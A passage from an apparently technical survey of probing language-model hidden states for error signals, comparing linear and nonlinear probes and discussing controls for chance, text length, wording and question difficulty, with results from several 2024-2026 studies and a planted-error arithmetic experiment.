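Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found both values in a real model. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. Most of its errors were in the hundreds digit, so the probes predicted that digit. The model got about half of the 800 additions in the dataset wrong, and the researchers held out 30% of the dataset for testing.

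In the last few layers, the best probes predicted the digit Gemma was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Other probes, trained on the correct sum, predicted the right digit more than 90% of the time, even though Gemma was often wrong.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of linear probe. A linear regression, which multiplies the hidden state by one weight vector and rounds the result to a digit, did poorly at every layer. It can work only if the ten digits lie in order along a line. A logistic regression with a separate weight vector for each digit did about as well as a nonlinear network. Both regressions use only weighted sums, so one linear probe's failure doesn't mean that every linear probe will fail.

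Sun and colleagues then built five error detectors. Three use one probe trained to predict Gemma's digit and another trained to predict the right digit, and report an error when the two disagree. One of these uses a pair of logistic probes, another a pair of neural networks, and the third a pair of "circular" probes, which convert the hidden state into an angle. The fourth detector uses two circular probes trained together, and the fifth is a neural network trained directly on whether the answer is right. Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

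None of the five detectors is a single linear probe for correctness. Even the one made of two logistic probes includes a comparison that the researchers added. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain both *a* and *b*, but not that Gemma has computed whether they differ. A single linear probe trained on the same states would have been a better test of that.

Sun and colleagues checked whether their network probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, the probes could recover each digit of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If they could add, they should also have predicted the sum at that layer, but the sum became decodable only much later. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that is already in the residual stream. This check covers only the addition, so a network probe could still make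 the comparison itself.

In practice, it may not matter where the comparison happens. Detectors trained on bare additions were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems in which Gemma wrote each calculation as an equation. The researchers also used a network detector to choose steps for Gemma to redo, and it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The best prompts fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all the correct ones unchanged.

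### Combinations with no apparent use

The mismatch of two yes-or-no properties is their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them holds. The argument for linear probes assumes that a model will not make an XOR linearly decodable unless computing it serves some purpose. Sam Marks tested this assumption in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

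Marks took about 1,500 statements about which country a city is in, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on the hidden state of Llama 2 13B at the final full stop. As expected, the probes predicted whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They also predicted the XOR of the two almost perfectly, which is true for Alice's statements without "not" and Bob's statements with it. Marks couldn't think of a reason for a model to compute this, and he had set out to show that it would not.

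The XOR might be decodable only because a hidden state with 5,120 coordinates contains almost any combination by accident. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's matrices. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but on the XOR they no longer beat the 75% that a linear probe can reach from those two features alone. The XOR was therefore decodable in the original model because of its training.

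The case for linear probes is weaker if trained models produce many XORs as by-products. A linear probe for "the model's digit differs from the right digit" might then succeed by detecting one of them. The model, not the probe, would still have compared the digits, but the probe's success would not be evidence that the model treats the mismatch as an error.

It is unclear how common such by-products are. One reader tried the experiment on a different model, using "Alice" and whether an Amazon review was positive as the two properties. Probes for each property were more than 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75%. Another reader tested the small model Pythia-70M and found scores above 75% only in the last layer at one point in its training.

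Another reader suggested that the XOR signal comes from interference. If the same attention heads help compute both properties, the model will encode each one slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. If so, the XOR signal should be fairly weak. This fits Marks's data, in which the hidden states varied much more with "not" and "Alice" than with their XOR.

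By-products of this kind can also make a linear probe fail on new data. Suppose the hidden state holds *a*, *b* and −ab equally strongly, and researchers train a probe for *a* on examples in which *b* is always −1. In these examples −ab equals *a*, so the probe will give the two equal weight and compute a − ab. When *b* is 1, this score is always zero, so the probe is no better than guessing. Marks found a milder effect. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" did worse on negated ones. Weaker XOR signals would explain why the probes did not fail completely.

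### The case for stronger probes

Some researchers reject the restriction to linear probes. As Belinkov reports, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that to measure how much information a hidden state holds about a property, researchers should use the most complex probe. The hidden state holds at least as much information as any probe extracts from it, so a weaker probe can only make the estimate worse.

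This argument about information is sound, but researchers who train error probes usually want to know something else. The text of a false equation already contains everything needed to find the mistake, so an ideal probe would find it even in an untrained network that preserved all of the text.

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed an alternative to control tasks, in which researchers apply a function to the hidden state and measure how much information about the property this removes. Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz, who found this criterion almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's in theory and in experiments.

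In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed measuring a probe's performance and complexity together. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. For example, 1,000 evenly balanced labels take 1,000 bits to send without a probe. A probe that always gives the true label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 1,000 × −log₂ 0.9, or about 152 bits. But the sender must also describe the probe, so using it shortens the message only if its description takes fewer than 848 bits. A probe that has memorised a long list of random tags needs a long description, so its total description length is high even if the probe is accurate.

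Measuring description length allows nonlinear probes but penalizes their complexity. It doesn't show whether the language model or the probe made the comparison, because a network that computes a mismatch from *a* and *b* needs only two hidden units and so has a short description.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which linear probes seemed to fail. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. They concluded that if the model represented the board internally, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

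Nanda and colleagues relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes became almost perfectly accurate. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the earliest layer tested and at the best one.

| Probe and label | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Network, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
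| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always choosing the most likely state of a square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

The reason is the same as in the mismatch example. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. Its colour therefore depends on the combination of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If the model encodes these two facts along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover the colour, but a nonlinear network can. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also finds that "mine" and "yours" work better as labels than black and white, and argues that they are the natural choice because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own.

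This case supports arguments for both nonlinear and linear probes. The nonlinear probe found the board when the linear probes did not, and a researcher with only the linear probes might have decided that the model did not track the game. But the nonlinear probe did not show how the model encodes the board. Nanda and colleagues discovered this by looking for a label that a linear probe could predict. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude from cases like this that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

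A low score from a linear error probe may mean that the researchers chose the wrong label. For instance, a model might encode that a step disagrees with an earlier one without encoding that it is false. Results from Othello-GPT suggest that models do not make every XOR of features linearly decodable, because a nonlinear probe could recover the colour of the discs from hidden states on which linear probes never exceeded 75% accuracy.

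### Networks against linear probes on wrong answers

Bhandari and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence for nonlinear error probes. Their probes predict whether the word "True" or "False" fits the answer it follows. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 training questions from Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B and removed duplicates, which left between 643,000 and 1.2 million training examples per model. Their nonlinear probe is a network with three hidden layers. They trained every probe and chose its model layer using only TriviaQA, then tested it without retraining on two other datasets, HaluEval and PopQA.

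The table gives the AUROC of the network first and that of the best linear probe second.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.759 / 0.711 | 0.745 / 0.703 | 0.653 / 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.633 | 0.678 / 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.732 / 0.632 | 0.678 / 0.671 | 0.573 / 0.672 |

On TriviaQA, the network was ahead by 0.05 to 0.10. It also had the highest score in five of the six tests on new datasets, although its lead was below 0.02 in two of those five. In the sixth, Qwen on PopQA, all three linear probes beat the network. The best of them was the plain mean difference, which had done poorly on TriviaQA. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and the models often asked for clarification, which the automatic grading marked as wrong. The PopQA scores may partly reflect how the probes handled these replies.

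A linear probe can also do badly because researchers have too little data to fit it well. The best linear probe on TriviaQA was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean difference, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the hidden states vary around the average for their label. LDA gives less weight to directions with a lot of variation unrelated to the label. If the mean difference is (1, 1) and the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 1 and 100, LDA's direction is (1, 0.01). With thousands of coordinates, Σ has millions of entries, and errors in estimating them can spoil the probe.

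Bhandari and colleagues found that this problem explained only part of the gap. Fitting LDA on all the data instead of 20,000 examples raised its AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen. Adding shrinkage, a standard correction for noisy estimates of Σ, then changed AUROC by at most 0.010.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the correctness signal. But their label compares two values, the appended word and the correctness of the answer, so another explanation is likely. If the language model only partly combines the two, a linear probe can use only that part, while a neural network probe can do the rest of the comparison itself. The neural network would then outperform the linear probe even if correctness lay along a single direction. The researchers acknowledge that their networks may be performing an operation like XOR.

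They also tested how many dimensions the signal needs. For Gemma, they kept only the *k* directions that account for most of the size of the hidden states, and retrained the network on those. With 64 of the 2,304 dimensions, the network kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 dimensions, its score on PopQA was no longer distinguishable from chance. This suggests that a network can perform well on its training dataset despite losing information it needs for other datasets. The signal itself could still have only one dimension, because a single direction with little variation could be missing from the first 64.

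Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of factual and false responses, and took the hidden state at the end of each text. A logistic regression and a network with 256 hidden units both had an average AUROC of 0.952, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.002 in each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. None of the twelve more complicated designs they tested beat the logistic regression.

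The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.834. LDA with shrinkage reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the logistic regression. Lee and colleagues infer that most of the apparent complexity in structure comes from the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix Σ. The mean difference accounted for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states, so a method that keeps only the largest directions could easily discard it.

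In one study, researchers removed the mean difference between the two classes from the hidden states, and the AUROC of a logistic regression fell to 0.499. They took this as confirmation that the direction is necessary. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the mean difference gives both classes the same average, and the logistic loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero. A linear probe would have failed on any dataset after this step. Only a nonlinear probe could have shown whether other information remained.

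The texts in this study came from the datasets, not from the models being probed. In a small test with 817 answers written by Qwen2.5-7B, the direction found on the dataset texts had an AUROC of only 0.477. Lee and colleagues therefore limit their claims to dataset texts, and a high linear score on these texts is not evidence that a model's own errors lie along the same direction.

The two studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly. Lee and colleagues used larger models and the plain label "factual or false", which requires no comparison with an appended word. They also had at most 20,000 examples per dataset, which may be too few for a network to find subtle nonlinear structure. Networks don't seem to have an advantage with the plain label on a model's own answers either. In the study of finished mathematics solutions by Yuan and colleagues, a linear probe scored 0.955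 and a network 0.944. Researchers could test whether the label explains the networks' advantage in the study by Bhandari and colleagues only by comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the same answers and at the same token, once with each label.

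## Ruling out chance, surface cues and difficulty

A linear probe is limited in what it can compute, but it can still score well without detecting an error signal. It can fit its training examples by chance, and on new examples it can use the length of the text, a date in the question or the difficulty of the problem. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

### How many labellings a plane can separate

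N points have 2ᴺ possible yes-or-no labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a flat boundary can separate. In *d* dimensions, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The points must be in general position, which for more than *d* points means that no *d* + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. Cover's own formula is for boundaries through the origin. The version here allows a constant term, which, as Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain, is equivalent to adding one dimension.

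*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of the existing points extends in two ways if a boundary that separates them can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways is the count for the same number of points in *d* − 1 dimensions. For example, a line in the plane can separate all 8 labellings of three points, and a cut point on a line can separate 6, so the total for four points in the plane is 8 + 6 = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

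Dividing the formula by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a boundary can separate a random labelling. This equals the probability of at most *d* heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is 1 when N is at most *d* + 1 and one half when N = 2(*d* + 1). Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe on them can separate every labelling of 4,097 points and half of the labellings of 8,194. The share falls from about 98% for 8,000 points to about 1% for 8,400. A few hundred reasoning traces are far below this limit, so, as with Di Cicco's 444 tasks, separating them perfectly is not evidence that the model encodes an error signal.

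A perfect fit is also weak evidence that a probe will classify new examples correctly. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training classes put it on opposite sides. When the training points do not outnumber the dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so its classification depends on which boundary the fitting procedure produces.

These results concern random labels, but real errors may cluster, and a boundary can separate two distant clusters however many points they contain. Researchers can also make separation by chance less likely by reducing the number of dimensions before they fit the probe. With 16 dimensions, a boundary can separate half of the random labellings of 34 points, but practically none of the random labellings of 600 points.

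Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate how many training examples a probe needs. For a logistic probe with 4,096 coordinates, their formula gives about 40,000 examples to guarantee an accuracy within 0.05 of the best possible. But they miscounted the possible probes. If each weight can take 2³² values, the number of probes is 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights, but they multiplied 2³² by the number of weights. With the correct count, the formula gives about 73 million examples. Such guarantees cover the worst case and are of little use here, so the evidence has to come from scores on held-out examples.

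### Testing on new problems

A probe must be tested on tasks or questions that were not in its training data. Di Cicco used one attempt per programming task, so no task could appear in both training and test data. In many other experiments, researchers sample several answers to each question. If they split these answers at random between training and test data, the probe can learn to recognise a question in training and then predict that question's usual outcome for the answers in the test set.

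*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that random splits in an earlier paper on the same model mistakenly put examples built from the same source item on both sides of the split. A smaller leak came from 195 mathematics items whose identifiers clashed. A probe that picks the best of several candidate answers was right 66.9% of the time on a split that these items crossed, and 62.7% on a split without them. Kirin now assigns each whole question to one side and checks this in code.

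Near-duplicate questions are harder to catch. For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) built a benchmark of 784 factual questions, many from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?" An automated audit of 400 of them flagged 63 groups of near-duplicates, and questions from the same group can appear in both the training and test sets. Kazei argues that this helps classifiers based on the question's text at least as much as it helps the probe. If so, it inflates the probe's raw accuracy more than its lead over those classifiers.

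### Shuffled labels and the choice of layer

In a permutation test, researchers shuffle the labels among the examples, refit the probe in the same way, and repeat this many times. The resulting scores show how well the procedure does when the labels are unrelated to the model's activations. If 4 of 999 shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. When a dataset contains several answers per question and these tend to share a label, the shuffling should preserve that tendency, or the p-value will be too small.

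The shuffled runs must also repeat every choice the researchers made, including the choice of layer. If 36 layers contain no signal and their AUROCs vary independently around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.03, the highest AUROC will average about 0.56. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real bias from picking the best layer is smaller. Kazei measured this bias for probes that used the best of 29 layers. With shuffled labels, the best layer beat a text classifier by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in one run in twenty. One of the real results, a lead of 0.94 points for Llama 3.2 3B, is within this range, and Kazei does not count it as evidence.

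Shuffling the labels can also reveal a problem with the assumed level of chance. Kirin's ranking probe should pick the best candidate 28% of the time by guessing, but four probes trained on shuffled labels were right 33% to 42% of the time. Kirin has not found the reason, so it compares each real probe with its own shuffled version. The weakest real probe is right 40% of the time, which is 12 points above the assumed level of chance but only 6 points above its shuffled version.

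A permutation test rules out only chance. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to text length as well as to any error signal, so a probe that uses only length will pass the test.

### Small test sets

The uncertainty of an AUROC depends mainly on the number of examples of the rarer outcome. In one of Kirin's tests, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.141 over simple features of the text, but the held-out data contained only about 19 wrong answers, so the 95% interval was wide, from 0.004 to 0.290. With four times as many questions, the gain was 0.111 and the interval was 0.056 to 0.169.

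Such intervals usually come from a bootstrap, in which researchers draw a new test set from the old one at random, with repeats, and recompute the score thousands of times. They need to draw all the answers to a question together, since those answers are not independent. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) likewise draws problems built from the same template together. Its difficulty probe beat a method based on problem length by 12 percentage points on 34 examples, with an interval of 2 to 26 points. These examples had also influenced the choice of the probe's direction, so they were not a true held-out test.

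To compare the accuracy of two classifiers on the same examples, Zhu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the examples on which both are right or both are wrong. If *a* examples are classified correctly only by the probe and *b* only by the baseline, the statistic is

(a − b)² / (a + b),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose that a = 24 and b = 12 on 200 examples. The probe is 6 points more accurate, and the statistic is 144/36 = 4.0, just above the threshold. With 100 examples and the same proportions, the lead is still 6 points but the statistic is only 2.0.

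### Wording

A probe may succeed because errors correlate with certain words. The usual control is a classifier that receives only the text. The simplest kind counts words and short phrases, giving less weight to common ones (TF-IDF). Stronger versions use sentence embeddings from another model or fine-tune a small language model on the task.

Researchers can also build test examples with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, rather than errors. On 220 queries with misleading cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text classifiers. An equivalent test for error probes would include correct solutions with many hesitant phrases and wrong solutions that sound confident.

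Another control trains the same probe on the input embeddings, which no layer has processed yet. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this baseline for properties of single words. Error probes, however, often use the last token. If every prompt ends with the same token, its embedding is identical in every example, and the baseline scores 0.5 however much the other words reveal. Averaging the embeddings over the whole text avoids this problem. The average reflects which words occur but not their order, so it can't distinguish "3 × 5 = 16" from "5 × 3 = 16", or show which of two numbers is the answer.

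An untrained model is a stricter control, because its attention layers mix information between tokens. Researchers keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones and fit the probe again. Random layers can preserve much of the information in their input in a form a linear probe can use, as they did in Alain and Bengio's digit-recognition network. If the probe does equally well on the random model, its score on the trained model is not evidence that the model has learned to represent errors.

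### Length

Long problems tend to be harder, and a hidden state can easily reflect how much text came before it. In Di Cicco's programming tasks, prompt length in tokens predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. Three nonlinear models given the same token count did no better than 0.657.

Di Cicco then removed length from the hidden states. For each coordinate hⱼ, he used the training tasks to fit a straight line that predicts it from the number of prompt tokens *n*, and replaced the coordinate with what the line does not explain:

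rⱼ = hⱼ − (αⱼ + βⱼn).

A new probe trained on these residuals had an AUROC of 0.842, so most of the signal does not depend on a linear effect of prompt length.

The regression removes only linear effects of length. If a coordinate grows with the square of the length, its residual is high for very short and very long prompts and low for those in between, and a probe can still use that residual. The regression may also remove too much, because if the model represents difficulty and longer tasks are harder, it removes part of that representation too. The drop of 0.039 therefore does not measure how much of the original score came from length.

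The study does not control for task difficulty or wording. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe that detected only the tier might score well. Testing the probe within each tier would show how much of the 0.842 score remains.

Solution length can also be related to the correctness label. In an early test by Kirin on GSM8K math word problems, the model could write at most 224 tokens, and 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the program could grade were correct. Many of the original "errors" were solutions that had reached the token limit before finishing. The same test cut each solution off at the final-answer line or just before the correct number first appeared, whichever came first. This kept the correct number out of the text but made the text's length depend on the label.

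### Dates and other features of the question

A language model's training data end at a cutoff date, and questions about later events usually mention a year. If a benchmark mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the cutoff, a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting the year.

Kazei therefore added obscure questions about events before the cutoff, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of those about events after the cutoff. A small set of text features, including the year, identified the questions about events after the cutoff with 95% accuracy.

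The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the question. Kazei compares it with the strongest of four baselines: a TF-IDF classifier; a classifier given the year and counts of words, digits and capitals; the same classifier with the subject area added; and the same again with the question's category, a rough measure of difficulty. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B.

| What the probe predicts | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best baseline | Probe |
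|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Correct or not, obscure questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% |

For questions from before the cutoff, the probe beats guessing by 32 points but the best baseline by only 3, which is less than the variation between folds. Its clearest advantage is in predicting whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer. This amounts to predicting how the reply will begin, since nearly all the refusals start with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction in the last layer corresponds to the word "as". A probe can predict a refusal without containing any information about errors.

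The contrast between correctness and refusal depends partly on the grading. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. When Kazei instead used labels from a stricter grader with web search, the probe's lead over the TF-IDF classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness.

The result also depends on the model. On balanced samples from PopQA, the probe for correctness beat the best baseline by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. On TriviaQA, the leads were 9.6 and 21.3 points. Size does not explain the difference, since the probe's lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model. Refusals do not explain most of it either. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, but the probe's lead was still 20.8 points after Kazei left the refusals out. These leads could still shrink against a better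 text classifier, because Kazei's baselines use simple, partly hand-made features.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Difficulty is harder to control for than length because no single number measures it. Researchers can avoid measuring it by sampling several answers to each question and comparing a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers are to the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain why the probe gives them different scores.

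Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, getting nine answers right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every answer to the hard question the same high error score and every answer to the easy question the same low score. Of the 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, it scores the wrong answer higher in 81, lower in 1 and the same in 18, so its AUROC is 0.90. But the 18 ties are all the pairs in which both answers are to the same question, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5.

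This control does not work for a probe applied before the answer begins. All answers sampled from one prompt start from the same hidden state, so the probe gives them the same score. Forecasts like Di Cicco's need an outside measure of difficulty instead, such as the success rates of people or of other models.

Kirin made the comparison early in the answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. It runs the same 48 layers four times on every token, and each pass starts from the hidden state that the previous pass produced. The questions are logic puzzles that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question. The probe is a logistic regression on hidden states from three layers in all four passes, averaged over the tokens and reduced to fewer dimensions.

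An earlier version of the test applied the probe just before the line with the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the gradable answers in one set already contained the correct conclusion at that point, so the probe's result could have reflected a finished answer. The new test uses only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer, and excludes answers that a detector flags as already containing a conclusion. Kirin finalized the detector and the rule for choosing the cut before generating the data.

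On 599 fresh questions, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. But the number of steps in the required proof and the length of the prompt together reached 0.686 without any information about the answer. Adding the hidden states to a baseline with all these features raised the AUROC by 0.073, but the interval for that increase included zero.

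Because this check came after the main result, Kirin repeated the experiment on 1,164 harder questions with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline now combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including the length of the proof and which option was correct. After seeing the main results, Kirin also fine-tuned two language models to predict correctness from the same text, and the table includes them. The within-question figures come from 73 pairs of answers to 43 questions.

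| Predictor | AUROC across questions | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Both of the above | 0.734 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.651 | 0.616 |

Across questions, the hidden states added 0.053 to the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval includes zero depends on the arbitrary order in which the software breaks ties when it assigns questions to folds, and this order can differ between machines. Over 31 random orders, the gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but the interval excluded zero in only 16 of them.

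The result is clearer when comparing answers to the same question. The probe gave the correct answer the better score in 74% of the pairs (interval 64% to 83%), and the order of ties hardly changed this. When Kirin scored every answer with a probe that had not been trained on its question, the correct answer scored better in 71% of all 237 available pairs. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the eventual outcome beyond the difficulty of the question.

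The probe may be detecting haste. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one did. The probe ordered 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The 48 tokens almost never include the conclusion itself, so the probe seems to detect an early sign that the model will answer soon. Because wrong answers usually come sooner on these puzzles, a probe could use this sign without the model representing any mistake. Kirin ran this check after seeing the results, and the smaller group has only 52 pairs.

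The text contains much of the same information. A TF-IDF classifier given the same tokens ordered 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, slightly more than the probe, and the fine-tuned DeBERTa model did about as well as the probe on both measures. On the earlier 599 questions, the comparison with DeBERTa depended on how Kirin labelled answers that gave more than one conclusion. When the last conclusion counted, DeBERTa scored 0.770 and the probe 0.758, but when the first one counted, DeBERTa scored 0.523 and the probe 0.777.

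The signal within questions did not clearly appear in two other tests. The probe correctly ordered 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50%, the chance level, but they also include values above 60%, so these tests do not rule out the signal.

### What the activations add

The comparisons with wording, length and question features can all take the same form. Let *B* be whatever the rival explanation uses, such as the length of the prompt, and let *h* be the hidden state. Most studies train one probe on each and subtract the scores:

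score(h) − score(B).

Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can hide a real contribution. Suppose that a hidden state encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, as with "run". Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on the hidden state does worse than one that knows only the word, and the difference is negative. Yet the hidden state contains exactly what the word lacks. Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes:

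score([B, h]) − score([B, 0]).

Here [B, h] is the two lists of numbers joined into one, and [B, 0] replaces the hidden state with zeros. Comparing them measures only what the hidden state adds to *B*, without penalizing it for lacking information that *B* already provides.

On Kirin's harder questions, subtracting the separate scores gives 0.683 − 0.681 = 0.002, which makes the hidden states look worthless, but the conditional comparison gives 0.734 − 0.681 = 0.053. Di Cicco's comparison of 0.842 with 0.657 has a similar weakness, although it does not change the conclusion there. If the probe had scored only 0.60 after length was removed, it would have fallen below the length baseline but still shown that the hidden states contained information other than length.

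When researchers score the probes by average log loss, the conditional difference estimates how many bits the hidden state adds about the label for someone who already has *B* and can use only a certain family of classifiers, such as linear ones. Hewitt and colleagues applied this measure to ELMo, with the word embeddings as *B*. Subtracting separate scores for the embeddings and the hidden state gave 0.20 bits about the part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, which suggests that the information fades. The conditional figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Most of the apparent loss was of information that the embeddings already contained.

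The baseline can include a hidden state. Kirin added the state at the end of the prompt to the baseline, and the states from the first 48 tokens of the answer still raised the AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089). So the start of the answer carried information that a linear probe could not get from the question alone.

Joining the two lists can fail if they are compressed together. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden coordinates along with a handful of text features. The compression kept the directions with the most variation, and in one dataset the text features received only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe was in effect a probe on hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the text features afterwards fixed this.

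A linear probe on the joined list can also miss a contribution that depends on a mismatch between *B* and *h*. If *B* holds the correct option and *h* holds the option the model is about to choose, the estimated gain could be close to zero, even though the two together determine whether the answer will be wrong.

A conditional gain also depends on how well the baseline uses the text. The model computes its hidden states from the same text, so they would add nothing to an ideal baseline. A gain over word counts shows that the model has computed something beyond word counts. When a fine-tuned DeBERTa model matches the probe, the probed model may still have computed the signal, but the probe's score is not evidence that it computed anything a small text classifier could not.

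## An experiment with planted errors in arithmetic

Comparing two sampled answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but the answers still differ in length, wording and much else. Goel and colleagues control for more by planting the errors themselves. They show a model two versions of the same partly solved problem, one with a correct first answer and one with a wrong first answer, and train a linear probe to distinguish the versions. The probe does this almost perfectly, but it predicts what happens to the model's final answer no better than chance. The researchers call this gap "knowing but not saying".

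### The problems and the planted errors

A program generated 500 arithmetic problems from 12 templates covering percentages, rates, fractions, compound interest and similar topics. Each problem has two to four steps, and the context given to the model already contains answers to the earlier steps, written as if the model had produced them. The program computes every intermediate result exactly, so labeling the errors requires no human or AI grader. The dataset has 1,400 traces: 500 without errors, 500 with an error at step 1, 250 with an error at step 2 and 150 with an error at step 3. The steps after an error continue from the wrong value.

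The experiment uses five types of error. The planted answer may be one too high, come from the wrong operator, have the wrong unit (such as hours instead of minutes) or be ten times too large. In percentage problems, it may use 100 − p in place of p, for example 80% instead of 20%.

In one of the fraction problems, the first step requires 3 × 3, and the corrupted version has 3 + 3 instead. The clean context therefore contains the answer 9 and the corrupted one contains 6, but both have the same question and the same prompt for the second step. If the second step is to subtract 4, the correct final answer is 5, but a model that uses the planted 6 will answer 2. To answer 5, the model has to redo the first step or otherwise disregard the planted value.

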